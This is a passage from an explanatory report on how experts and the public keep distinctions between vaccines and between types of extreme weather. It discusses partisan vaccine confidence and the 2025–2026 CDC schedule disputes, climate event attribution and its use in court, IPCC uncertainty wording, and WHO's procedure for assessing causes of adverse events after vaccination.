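| COVID-19 | 48 | 79 | 28 | 51 |

Each party's figures have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the margin for a gap between the parties is roughly 8 or 9. The hepatitis B gap is well above that and unlikely to be due to chance, but the survey is too imprecise to show that the flu vaccine divides the parties more than the hepatitis B vaccine does.

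Republicans clearly distinguish between vaccines: their confidence is more than 50 points lower for COVID-19 than for polio. Democrats give nearly the same answer about all five vaccines. That agrees with the usual expert view that all five are safe, but it does not show whether Democrats know how the vaccines differ. Republicans' distinctions do not closely follow the vaccines' known reactions. They have less confidence in the hepatitis B vaccine than in MMR, even though MMR causes seizures far more often than the hepatitis B vaccine causes severe allergic reactions.

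Safety scares do not explain which vaccines became partisan. The most famous scare followed Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study, now discredited, which linked MMR to autism. Vaccination rates fell in Britain, but Kahan reported in 2013 that American MMR rates had stayed at or above 90 percent for over a decade, apart from local pockets of refusal. Familiarity does not explain the difference either, because the flu and hepatitis B vaccines are both decades old.

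A political explanation fits better, because hepatitis B, flu and COVID-19 are the three vaccines in the table that the CDC had just stopped recommending for every child, while still recommending MMR and polio vaccines for all. But a single survey taken after the decision cannot show that the decision caused the gaps. KFF and *The Washington Post* had already found a partisan divide among parents over flu and COVID-19 vaccines in the summer of 2025. The hepatitis B gap might also have opened years before the decision, and officials may have chosen vaccines that their supporters already doubted.

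Confidence in MMR is also less firm than the table suggests, because only 48 percent of adults were very confident in its safety. In May, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults about four false claims, including that MMR has been proven to cause autism. About 31 percent gave a mixture of true and false answers and were unsure about at least half the claims. Forty-four percent of Republicans were in this group, compared with 18 percent of Democrats. A politician who attacked MMR might find many Republicans open to persuasion, even though most now trust it.

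### Vaccination rates

States' vaccination rates follow a different pattern from opinion. *Political polarization, educational attainment, and childhood vaccination coverage in the United States* (Lin and Mirsattari, 2026) compared states from 2014 to 2024. MMR coverage averaged 89.7 percent in states where Republicans won less than half of the presidential vote and 87.3 percent in the other states. After adjustment for factors such as income, education and race, each additional 10 points of Republican vote share was associated with MMR coverage about 1.1 points lower. Polio coverage differed by 1.3 points between the two groups. Hepatitis B coverage was almost identical, at 91.1 and 90.9 percent.

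Vaccination coverage therefore differed slightly between the states for two vaccines that both parties trust, but hardly at all for the hepatitis B vaccine, which now divides the parties. Timing may partly explain this, because the hepatitis B figures end in 2021. Coverage also depends on school rules, exemptions and access to doctors, and hospitals have usually given the first hepatitis B dose soon after birth.

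Lin and Mirsattari found that the link between party and MMR coverage did not strengthen significantly over the decade, so the link probably did not begin with COVID-19. The link itself is uncertain. States' political leanings barely changed during the period, which makes it hard to separate the effect of politics from other long-standing differences between Republican and Democratic states. Lin and Mirsattari also cite a study of more than 2,000 counties, by Dong and colleagues, in which MMR coverage in Republican-leaning counties was as high as elsewhere or higher. In Lin and Mirsattari's own comparison of counties within each of four states, coverage was somewhat lower in more Republican counties, but the difference was not statistically significant.

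### Did distrust of COVID-19 vaccines spread?

Some researchers worried that hostility to COVID-19 vaccines would spread to older ones. The studies that Viskupič and Wiltse review had conflicting results. During the pandemic, the intention to get a flu shot rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans, and people who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine were less likely to vaccinate their pets. But a Finnish study found that attitudes to flu vaccination had improved, and an American study that followed college students found they had become less hesitant about it. Correlations between avoiding one vaccine and avoiding another are also hard to interpret, because people who distrusted vaccines before the pandemic may have avoided all of them.

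Viskupič and Wiltse tested spillover in an experiment in South Dakota in April 2024. They analysed answers from 591 registered voters. One group read a message encouraging flu vaccination, another read the same message with a note that they could get a COVID-19 vaccine at the same time, and a control group read neither. The average likelihood of getting a flu shot, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.6 in both the control group and the group that read about the two vaccines. Among Republicans, it was 3.1 in the control group and 3.3 in the group that read about the two vaccines, a difference that was not statistically significant.

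This is reassuring for doctors who want to mention both vaccines, but it is limited evidence against spillover. Fewer than 5 percent of the people invited took part, and two-thirds of those analysed had had a flu shot the previous season. The experiment also tested only the effect of a reminder, more than three years after COVID-19 vaccines arrived. Someone who had already turned against flu shots because of the pandemic would probably give the same answer with or without the reminder. In the control group, Republicans were much less willing than Democrats to get a flu shot (3.1 compared with 4.5), and the reason cannot be determined from this experiment.

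If partisanship over COVID-19 vaccines spread to other vaccines, it seems to have done so selectively, because Republicans still trust the polio and MMR vaccines. The flu vaccine would be an obvious first place for it to spread, since flu and COVID-19 are both respiratory diseases and people often get the two shots at the same appointment. Hepatitis B has no such connection with COVID-19, so the partisan gap over its vaccine probably needs another explanation.

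### The federal schedule

The hepatitis B vaccine had avoided controversy partly because health officials, advised by experts, made the decisions. In 2025 the choice of experts became political. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC on who should get each vaccine, and chose new ones. The new panel voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B shots for newborns and on COVID-19 shots.

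On 5 January 2026, the CDC announced a shorter childhood vaccine schedule. Together with changes that began in October 2025, it cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11. Flu and COVID-19 vaccines moved to "shared clinical decision-making", in which parents decide after talking to a doctor. The CDC kept recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for certain high-risk groups and left other families to decide with their doctors.

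An agency can stop recommending a vaccine for everyone without finding it unsafe. Nan (2026) reports in *Vaccine communication* that supporters defended changes to vaccine recommendations as improving transparency and parental choice, while the American Academy of Pediatrics called the removal of universal recommendations "dangerous and unnecessary". Parents who hear only that a vaccine is no longer routinely recommended may reasonably wonder whether something is wrong with it.

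The AAP and other medical groups sued. On 16 March, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the January schedule and set aside the new panel's votes. He also barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, because the law requires balanced advisory panels and he considered some of the appointees "distinctly unqualified". Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reported that the administration appealed only the ruling on appointments. At a hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges questioned Murphy's reasons for blocking the appointees. The panel had not met since March, and the January cuts remained blocked.

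President Trump responded to the setback with an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and urging parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. Parents could therefore hear the president recommend fewer vaccines while a court order kept the CDC from cutting its schedule.

The dispute also affects state law. Kahan and Landrum quoted a Connecticut statute that based the state's standard for childhood vaccination on the schedules of ACIP, the AAP and a family doctors' association. A rule like this keeps legislators out of medical decisions as long as the three bodies agree. Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that, in a separate case, a federal judge in California let a group of states challenge the cuts, partly because the states might have to adjust their laws.

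Kennedy predicted that the shorter schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Of the people in KFF's January survey who had heard about the changes, 53 percent said they now trusted federal health agencies less and 14 percent said they trusted them more. Even among supporters of the Make America Healthy Again movement, about as many trusted the agencies less (27 percent) as more (28 percent).

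Democrats' trust in the CDC as a source of vaccine information fell from 88 percent in September 2023 to 64 percent in September 2025 and 55 percent in January 2026, when Republicans' trust was 43 percent. An Axios/Ipsos poll, which asked a different question, found a similar decline. According to CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*, trust in federal recommendations fell from 81 to 66 percent among Democrats and from 69 to 63 percent among Republicans between June 2025 and March 2026. The partisan gap shrank from 12 points to 3 because Democrats lost trust faster.

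Many Democrats evidently judge vaccines separately from the agency that recommends them, since 85 percent were confident in the hepatitis B vaccine although only 55 percent trusted the CDC. Some may have turned to other experts. In the Axios/Ipsos poll, 35 percent of all respondents trusted the AAP's guidelines more than the CDC's, and only 8 percent trusted the CDC's more.

### "Not ruled out"

Until November 2025, the CDC's website stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The agency then revised it to state that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism, and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Scientific American quoted Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, as saying that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering more than 5.6 million people, had found no link.

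The new wording blurs two of the experts' distinctions. Parents often first notice signs of autism at about the age when children receive several vaccines, so a diagnosis after a shot is common and is an adverse event in the technical sense. Calling it a reaction would require evidence that vaccinated children develop autism more often than others, and the large studies did not find that. The phrase "infant vaccines" also casts the same suspicion on every shot a baby receives, whatever it contains. No study can rule out a tiny effect, but that is true of any medicine or food.

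Böhm, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, tested the change on 2,989 American adults. One group read the old statement, another read the new one and a third read neither. The Bernhard Nocht Institute for Tropical Medicine's *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations* reports that people who read the new version thought side effects were more likely and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and became more receptive to typical science-denial arguments, such as selective citation of studies. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) adds that the researchers do not object to openness about uncertainty, as long as it is proportionate to the evidence.

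CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the official wording had a similar effect on people regardless of their political affiliation. Such wording can therefore raise doubts about vaccines in general without widening the gap between the parties. Party cues usually widen that gap, but this statement did not, perhaps because people read it as coming from a health agency and not from a politician.

The experiment measured people's intentions after they had read a statement they might never have seen otherwise. Outside the experiment, KFF found no notable change between 2023 and 2026 in belief that MMR has been proven to cause autism, although that claim is stronger than the CDC's new wording. Most people pay little attention to official health guidelines, and many rely on their own doctors. In KFF's May survey, adults with a trusted health care provider were less likely to believe the false claims,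 even after KFF controlled for party, education and insurance.

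## What became of the difference between "caused by" and "made more likely by" climate change?

Heat waves occurred long before coal power stations existed, so a very hot week does not by itself show that emissions were to blame. Scientists can, however, estimate how much more likely emissions made it. When people have seizures after a vaccination, researchers can likewise estimate how many extra cases the vaccine caused without knowing which ones they were.

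Until the early 2000s, most climate scientists avoided saying even that climate change had made a particular weather event more likely. Wehner (2023), in *Connecting extreme weather events to climate change*, recalls that they would say only that such an event was consistent with expectations. In January 2003, after heavy rain flooded his house in Oxford, the physicist Myles Allen proposed that scientists could measure the human influence on severe weather. His proposal grew into event attribution, which estimates how much human-caused climate change altered the likelihood or intensity of a particular weather event.

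### From two probabilities to a ratio

Researchers begin by defining the event, which means choosing a place, a period and a threshold. They might choose a city and ask about years in which the hottest day is at least 4.7°C above what was normal for the year's hottest day before human emissions warmed the climate. They then estimate two probabilities. P1 is the chance of such a year in today's climate, and P0 is the chance in a climate without human emissions. Weather records help with P1. Nobody has records from a modern world without emissions, so researchers estimate P0 with climate models and statistics. The results give two measures:

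probability ratio = P1 / P0

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − P0 / P1

If P0 is 0.01 and P1 is 0.05, the ratio is 5 and the fraction is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8. Over a thousand years, we would expect about 10 of these events without emissions and 50 with them, so 40 of the 50, or 80 percent, are extra.

A journalist who reports that climate change caused 80 percent of a heat wave wrongly suggests that emissions supplied 80 percent of the heat. The invented figures below illustrate the error. In them, the temperature of the year's hottest day follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and emissions have raised its average by 1.4°C.

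| Hottest day, compared with the old average | P0 | P1 | Probability ratio | Fraction of attributable risk | Warming's share of the extra heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6°C hotter | 0.1 | 0.274 | 2.7 | 0.64 | 53% |
| 4.7°C hotter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 6.2°C hotter | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 | 0.88 | 22% |

Emissions add the same 1.4°C in every row. At the middle threshold, they account for 80 percent of the risk but only 29 percent of the extra heat, and the gap between the two figures widens as the event becomes more extreme. The same warming can produce a ratio of 2.7 or 8, depending on the threshold chosen.

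Experts have disagreed in public because of this difference. In 2011, Randall Dole and colleagues attributed most of the heat in Russia's 2010 heat wave to natural variability, while Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80 percent probability that Moscow's July record would not have occurred without warming. Friederike Otto and colleagues showed the next year that both findings could be true, since the first concerned the size of the heat wave and the second its likelihood.

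A more defensible reading of the 0.8 is that there is an 80 percent chance that the event would not have happened without emissions. In 2016 Alexis Hannart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others worked out when this holds. One condition is that emissions never prevent an event of the same kind that would otherwise have occurred. They also gave a formula for whether emissions are enough to produce the event in a year that would otherwise have escaped it:

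1 − (1 − P1) / (1 − P0) = 1 − 0.95/0.99 = 0.04

Emissions were therefore probably necessary for this heat wave but far from sufficient, because it also needed the right weather. This is hard to get across. *Attributions for extreme weather events* (McClure, Noy and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that people prefer a single cause that is sufficient to explain an event. For instance, people explain Einstein's achievements by calling him a genius rather than by listing intelligence, hard work and luck.

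The two phrases become closer in meaning when P0, the probability of the event without climate change, is almost zero. World Weather Attribution, a group that publishes rapid studies, estimated that climate change had made the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest at least 150 times more likely, which gives a fraction of attributable risk above 0.99. "Caused by" is then fair if the question is whether the heat wave would have happened anyway, but it still exaggerates how much of the heat came from emissions.

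### Trends, events, damage and emitters

In December 2021 the Marshall Fire destroyed roughly 1,000 buildings in Boulder County, Colorado. Someone who asks whether climate change was responsible could mean at least four things.

| Kind of study | Question about the fire |
|---|---|
| Trend detection | Has dangerous fire weather become more common over several decades? |
| Event attribution | Did climate change make that month's dry conditions more likely or more severe? |
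| Impact attribution | How many of the buildings would have survived without climate change? |
| Source attribution | How much did one company's oil and gas contribute? |

Fire weather could be getting worse even if a particular fire owed little to that trend, and the damage also depends on where people built their houses and what they built them from. The trend is a good reason to change building codes, whoever produced the emissions, but a court that orders an oil company to pay for a burned house needs some answer to how much the trend contributed to that fire and to the damage.

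Those are also the newest areas of research. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), which announced a major review of the field, describes impact attribution as still emerging. In research on emission sources, Yann Quilcaille and colleagues reported in 2025 that emissions from 180 fossil fuel and cement producers accounted for about half of the increase in heat wave intensity since the late nineteenth century.

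### Probability or storyline?

Some scientists think comparing probabilities is the wrong way to study certain events. The alternative is the storyline approach, which McClure and colleagues liken to an accident investigation. Researchers take the weather pattern that actually occurred, change only the temperature and moisture to match a world without emissions, and see how the event would have differed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a study of this kind on Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022. Kevin Reed and Michael Wehner altered the sea temperature and humidity and found that the storm dropped 18 percent more rain than it would have in a pre-industrial climate.

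The two approaches can seem to contradict each other. After severe floods around Boulder in September 2013, Martin Hoerling and colleagues concluded that climate change had probably made such heavy rain less likely there. Pardeep Pall and colleagues later took the large-scale weather pattern as given and found that human influence had increased the rainfall by about 30 percent. Both findings could be right if warming makes the pattern rarer but adds moisture to it.

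Kevin Trenberth and other supporters of storylines argued in 2015 that models simulate heat and moisture much better than winds and storm tracks. A probability study may find no effect because the model is poor, and the public may hear that climate change had no effect. The opposite worry is that a storyline study takes the weather pattern as given and so leaves out any change in how often it occurs. In a warmer and wetter atmosphere, such a study will tend to find that emissions made the rain heavier, even for a kind of storm that is disappearing.

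Which error is worse depends on the use. An engineer designing a drain needs to know how often to expect heavy rain, so a probability is more useful. Someone who wants to know why a particular flood reached the second floor may learn more from a storyline. The National Academies want more studies that apply several approaches to the same event, which should make the science more reliable but could confuse the public. McClure and colleagues describe focus groups in which Shannon Osaka and Rob Bellamy presented differing results on California's 2011–2017 drought. Many participants fell back on their earlier belief that climate change was only a secondary factor.

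### Why doubling matters in court

In an American civil case, a claimant generally has to prove that a claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true. The fraction of attributable risk is above 0.5 exactly when the probability ratio is above 2, so evidence that climate change more than doubled a risk can look like legal proof.

Judges had used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals long before anyone applied it to weather. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects needed evidence that it had more than doubled the risk. Allen had legal liability in mind from the beginning. In 2004 he, Peter Stott and Dáithí Stone reported that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a heat wave like the one that killed tens of thousands of Europeans in 2003.

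A legal rule that requires a doubling of risk turns a small difference in evidence into a large difference in outcome. A risk ratio of 1.9 gives an attributable fraction of 47 percent and a ratio of 2.1 gives 52 percent, so one claimant could lose everything and another win in full, even though the uncertainty in most estimates is far larger than the gap between them. Some American courts do not require doubling, and some do not consider it sufficient.

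Doubling is an even worse test for a single company. Suppose an oil producer is responsible for 3 percent of the warming in the earlier example. Without its emissions, P1 would fall only from 0.05 to about 0.048, so the company made the heat wave about 4 percent more likely. Under the doubling rule, nearly every emitter could escape liability, even if their combined emissions had multiplied the risk by five. A court could instead divide the damages according to each company's share, but it would then be relying on source attribution, not the doubling rule.

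### What changed between 2016 and 2026

The National Academies reviewed event attribution in 2016 and again in July 2026. Both committees judged confidence separately for each type of event, not for the field as a whole. The table draws on later summaries of the two reviews.

| Type of event | Confidence in 2016 | Confidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat and cold | Highest | Highest |
| Heavy rain | Middle | High for large-scale rain |
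| Drought | Middle | Below heat and cold |
| Hurricanes | Lower | Higher for storm intensity, low for a specific hurricane |
| Wildfires | Lower | High for fire weather, low for a specific fire |
| Severe thunderstorms and tornadoes | Low | Lowest |

The influence of climate change is easiest to identify in extreme heat, because temperature records are long and warming affects heat directly. Thunderstorms and tornadoes are too small for most global climate models to simulate, and records of past ones are patchy. Since 2016, longer records, better satellite observations and larger sets of model runs have helped researchers separate human influence from natural variability. Many poorer countries still lack reliable records, which lowers confidence there even for events that scientists understand well elsewhere.

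The entries for hurricanes and wildfires are easy to misreport. In Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*, the committee's chair, the atmospheric scientist James Hurrell, lists tropical storm intensity and dangerous fire weather among the areas of high confidence. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, reports that the review found low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes or wildfires to climate change. Both reports are accurate, because a scientist can be sure that hot, dry and windy days are becoming more common and still not know why one fire spread as it did.

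Experts therefore kept their distinctions during a decade of political argument and added finer ones. In *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report*, the climate scientist Michael Mann (2026) praises the 2026 review overall but suggests that attacks on climate science may have made the committee too cautious, perhaps without its members realising. His main example is the committee's treatment of his research on the summer jet stream, which found that a pattern that traps heat and rain in place had become three times as common in half a century. The committee wrote that nobody had yet "definitively linked" such changes to human-caused warming. Scientists often consider a new finding less settled than its discoverer does, so this wording is weak evidence of political pressure.

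### The attack on the review

The committee did face pressure. On the day it first met, in November 2024, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accused the National Academies of "stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation". Allies of the oil industry filed public-records requests for members' correspondence, and Eos reports that two people left the committee under pressure.

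Republican leaders of the House science committee wrote to the National Academies in April 2026 to ask about the panel's activities, citing "the appearance of impropriety and member bias". They wrote again on 16 July, the day the review came out, complaining that the answers had not been frank enough. In this second letter they promised to consider "all appropriate oversight tools", which POLITICO's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal fight* (2026) describes as a subpoena threat. Hurrell replied that the panel's members had concentrated on their assigned task and ignored the criticism. He also said that scientists had developed the field to understand human-caused climate change and its effects, not for use in court.

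Pielke's *Weather Attribution Alchemy* makes a more detailed case against event attribution. He accepts that human-caused climate change is real and risky, but calls event attribution "tactical science", research that serves legal and political ends. He quotes Otto, then World Weather Attribution's chief scientist, as saying it was "originally suggested with the courts in mind". He has better evidence for this than Hurrell, since Allen's 2003 proposal was titled "Liability for climate change". But a scientist's motive does not determine whether a probability ratio is correct, and Pielke himself says that tactical science is not necessarily bad. His complaint that groups often publicise rapid studies before peer review is more useful, and the National Academies' committee recommended periodic peer review for programmes that produce such studies.

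Pielke also argues that scientists turned to event attribution because the usual method, trend detection, had not given strong enough results. As he reads the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, it has found increases in heat waves and heavy rain but not in hurricanes, floods, tornadoes or drought. This summary is slightly too simple, because the panel concluded in 2021 that the proportion of tropical cyclones reaching the strongest categories had likely risen. The lack of a detectable trend can also be very weak evidence that a rare event has not become more likely. If the annual chance of a heat wave in one city has risen from 1 to 5 percent, the city still has about a 21 percent chance of seeing none in 30 years. However, an attribution study without a trend to check against depends heavily on its models, which is a good reason for low confidence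 in cases such as tornadoes.

Neither side in Washington paid much attention to the differences between event types. POLITICO reports that Republicans questioned the integrity of the whole enterprise, while Democratic lawmakers and environmentalists argued that the review more clearly established fossil fuel companies' responsibility for heat waves, floods and hurricanes. The committee was less confident in attributing individual hurricanes to climate change than heat waves, and it made no recommendations on how to use the science.

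### *Suncor v. Boulder*

The city and county of Boulder sued the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, lists the harms behind the claim as heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods. These include the types of event that scientists attribute to climate change most confidently and some that they find much harder to attribute. Boulder would probably need different evidence for each, but no court has yet reached the stage of considering it.

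Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed in 2025, and the companies appealed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) states the main question as whether federal law rules out state-law claims over the effects of greenhouse gas emissions on the global climate. The justices added a second question, whether they have jurisdiction to hear the case, and neither question concerns the quality of attribution science.

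The Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that several justices doubted the companies' claim that the structure of the Constitution alone bars such suits. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought part of their argument came close to a test of causation, which a state court could settle by examining the facts. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution that crosses their borders. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, argued that the case was about deception, not emissions. That would move the argument towards what the companies told the public, but Boulder would still have to connect the deception to its losses.

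A decision is likely in 2027. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026) notes that only eight of the nine justices heard the case, so a tie is possible. A tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place, and a finding that the court has no jurisdiction would also let Boulder's lawsuit continue. If the companies win on the main question, judges may never have to decide what a probability ratio proves in such cases.

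Some legislatures have tried to keep judges from reaching that question. By July 2026, at least five Republican-led states had passed laws shielding fossil fuel companies from responsibility for climate damage, and Republicans in Congress had proposed a bill to stop such suits nationwide. The Washington Examiner's *Environmental groups urge Supreme Court to keep costly climate change lawsuits alive* describes the other side as climate activists and "Democratic-led jurisdictions". Whether a town can recover its costs may therefore depend more on which party governs its state than on whether it suffered a heat wave or a tornado.

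### How people respond to the wording

The three news headlines that Pielke quotes as examples of overclaiming all keep the language of probability. The BBC, for instance, wrote that climate change had made a heat wave in the United States and Mexico "35 times more likely". This is a tiny sample, but it shows that journalists can keep the distinction in a headline.

Readers also seem to accept such wording. *Communicating the links between climate change and heat waves* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 3,902 American adults after the heat wave of July 2023. One control group read about cheetahs, and another about the heat wave with no mention of climate change. Other groups read about the heat wave and were also told that climate change had made the heat at least "5 times more likely" or "400% more likely", or that such a heat wave used to come once in five years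 and would now come at least once a year. Some versions of the "5 times" message also explained the physics or the research method.

Every message strengthened the belief that climate change had made the heat wave more likely, even the one that never mentioned climate change, perhaps because it reminded people of earlier news. The 400 percent version had the largest effect. The share who thought climate change had made the heat wave "a lot" or "extremely" more likely was 6 percentage points higher in that group than in the cheetah group, but only 1 point higher than in the "5 times" group, which read about the same increase. The version about years did less to convince people of the link but increased support for government action on heat. The researchers found no consistent difference between the parties and no backlash among people who dismiss climate change. They did not ask whether anyone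 took "more likely" to mean "caused", so the experiment cannot show whether readers understood the distinction or only became more convinced of a connection.

The reaction can be worse when a politician makes the link, which fits other research on party cues. In *Extreme weather events and the politics of climate change attribution*, Hai and Perlman (2022) ran a survey experiment in which some Americans read about a politician who linked wildfires to climate change. Republicans who read this thought the politician less able to handle weather disasters. They also became less supportive of measures to protect people from similar disasters, although a firebreak works the same way whether or not climate change dried the forest. Thomas-Walters and colleagues attributed their message to scientists, which may explain why they found no backlash, but the two experiments also measured different things.

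### Does the public separate types of event?

*Comparing public and scientific extreme event attribution to climate change* (Zanocco, Mote and colleagues, 2024) reports how confident 1,071 Americans were in September 2021 that human-caused climate change was behind the increased frequency and severity of five types of event. The share who were very or extremely confident was 47 percent for wildfires, 42 percent for heat, 37 percent for heavy rain and flooding, 36 percent for hurricanes and 33 percent for tornadoes. The 2016 review would have put these in the same order, apart from wildfires.

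Respondents who connected wildfires with climate change may not have been very wrong. The survey took place during a historic fire season, which probably made the connection easier to make. But the question was about a general increase in wildfires, not any particular fire, and by 2026 scientists were confident about the increase in fire weather.

Zanocco and colleagues also scored each person's answers against the 2016 review. The median respondent matched it on two events out of five. Democrats matched it less often than others, but this does not mean that they distinguished less between events. Someone who answered "slightly confident" to every question would have matched the review on four events, compared with two for "not at all confident" and one for "very confident". Democrats were more confident about every type of event, so they tended to lose points for tornadoes and hurricanes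 even if they ranked the events correctly.

A much larger survey found less sign of a distinction. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 71,922 people in 68 countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents' average belief that climate change had worsened extreme weather in their country ranged only from 3.67 for wildfires to 3.94 for heat waves. People who gave a high answer for one of the six types of event usually gave high answers for the others. Most seem to hold a general view of climate change and adjust it slightly for each hazard. However, the survey did not include tornadoes, the type of event for which the scientific evidence is weakest.

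People who attributed extreme weather to climate change were also more likely to support climate policies. This is a correlation, and people who already want climate policies may be more likely to attribute a storm to climate change. For five of the seven hazards studied, support had no clear link to how much of a country's population had been exposed, and the links for the other two disappeared after further checks.

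In the United States, how strongly people attribute extreme weather to climate change still differs by party. Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, studied 1,451 Americans in 2025. Democrats' average attribution score was 4.52 and Republicans' was 3.94, a gap of half a standard deviation among Republicans. Participants also chose between a larger bonus for themselves and lower carbon emissions, which the researchers made real by trading emission certificates. Democrats chose lower emissions more often. Using official records of recent extreme weather in participants' home counties, the researchers found no sign that experiencing it had changed the difference between the parties.

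## How have experts tried to keep distinctions in use, and what worked?

Climate scientists kept their distinctions between types of event through a decade of political argument, but most of the public never adopted them. Experts in several fields have tried to keep distinctions in use by giving words fixed meanings, writing procedures for judging individual cases, or specifying physical precautions for each category. A few tested what happens when a public message treats separate issues as one.

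### Words with fixed meanings

The IPCC uses two scales so that its hundreds of authors mean the same thing by the same words. The confidence scale, which runs from very low to very high, reflects how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. The likelihood scale assigns probabilities to seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1 percent) to "virtually certain" (above 99 percent). Confidence differs from likelihood, since someone can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads.

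*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how 223 volunteers from a university community in Illinois understood the likelihood phrases. Everyone read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each phrase was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could click a button at any time to see the official definitions. Two more groups saw numbers beside each phrase, either the official range or a narrower one. The table gives the median estimates for the first two groups combined and for the last two combined.

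| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median estimate without numbers in the text | Median estimate with numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. Putting numbers in the text restored the distinction, though the median for "very unlikely", 17 percent, was still well above the official limit. It also cut the share of estimates outside the official ranges from 53 to 41 percent. Being able to look up the definitions helped much less. The researchers had rewritten some sentences to include the two "unlikely" phrases, and the resulting double negatives, such as a claim that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent, may have caused some of the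 confusion.

The main result held up in other countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers to the text made the phrases easier to tell apart. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

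Budescu also wanted the panel to change its definitions to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new thresholds from how Americans use the phrases. About 40 percent of British and Australian interpretations fell within these thresholds, compared with 26 percent for the official ones. But the new range for "very likely" would be wider, making the phrase less informative to a careful reader. The IPCC's 2021 report kept the old thresholds and explained them in a footnote. The scale therefore works better among the report's authors, who have to use it, than among readers, who may never see the footnote.

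### A procedure for each case

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a procedure for investigating whether a vaccine caused one person's illness, because case counts cannot show this. WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019) illustrates the procedure with a five-month-old boy who developed a fever two days after a meningococcal vaccine and had a seizure three days later.

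1. **Eligibility.** Reviewers confirm that the vaccination came before the illness and that they have a valid diagnosis. The boy had meningoencephalitis, an inflammation of the brain and the membranes around it. The reviewers then ask whether this one vaccine caused this one illness.
2. **Checklist.** They look first for strong evidence of another cause. Next they consider whether the vaccine is known to cause such an illness, and whether a defective product, a mistake by staff or anxiety about the injection could be responsible. If any of these is possible, they check whether the illness began within a plausible time. They also look for strong evidence against a link, and for other factors such as earlier illnesses and medicines. The boy's spinal fluid tested positive for herpes simplex virus, and an investigation found no fault in how staff had handled the vaccine.
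3. **Algorithm.** A flow chart leads from the answers to a provisional conclusion. The herpes result points away from the vaccine, but reviewers still have to work through the remaining questions.
4. **Classification.** The illness may be consistent with a causal link to vaccination, inconsistent with one, or indeterminate. Reviewers can also call a case unclassifiable if they lack essential information. They class the boy's illness as inconsistent, or coincidental, because the virus explains it.

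In another example from the manual, a two-year-old boy's arm became paralysed 24 days after he received oral polio vaccine. This vaccine contains weakened live virus, which very rarely causes paralysis, and a laboratory found vaccine strains in the boy's stool. Reviewers classed his illness as consistent with a causal link. Both children fell ill after a vaccination, but the procedure gives officials a reason to treat the cases differently. It also helps them choose a remedy, because staff mistakes call for better training, while officials may need to withdraw a defective batch.

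The procedure still depends on judgment. In a third example, a girl who died ten days after an MMR shot had a low platelet count, which both the vaccine and dengue fever can cause. The evidence supported three different conclusions on the flow chart. WHO reports that a 2017 trial in India and Zimbabwe found "realistic agreement" between assessors, a vague phrase. Critics argue that the current method makes it too hard to blame a new vaccine, because reviewers look for published evidence that it can cause the illness, and there may not be any yet. The indeterminate class partly addresses this problem, since reviewers can use it to flag a possible new reaction for further study.

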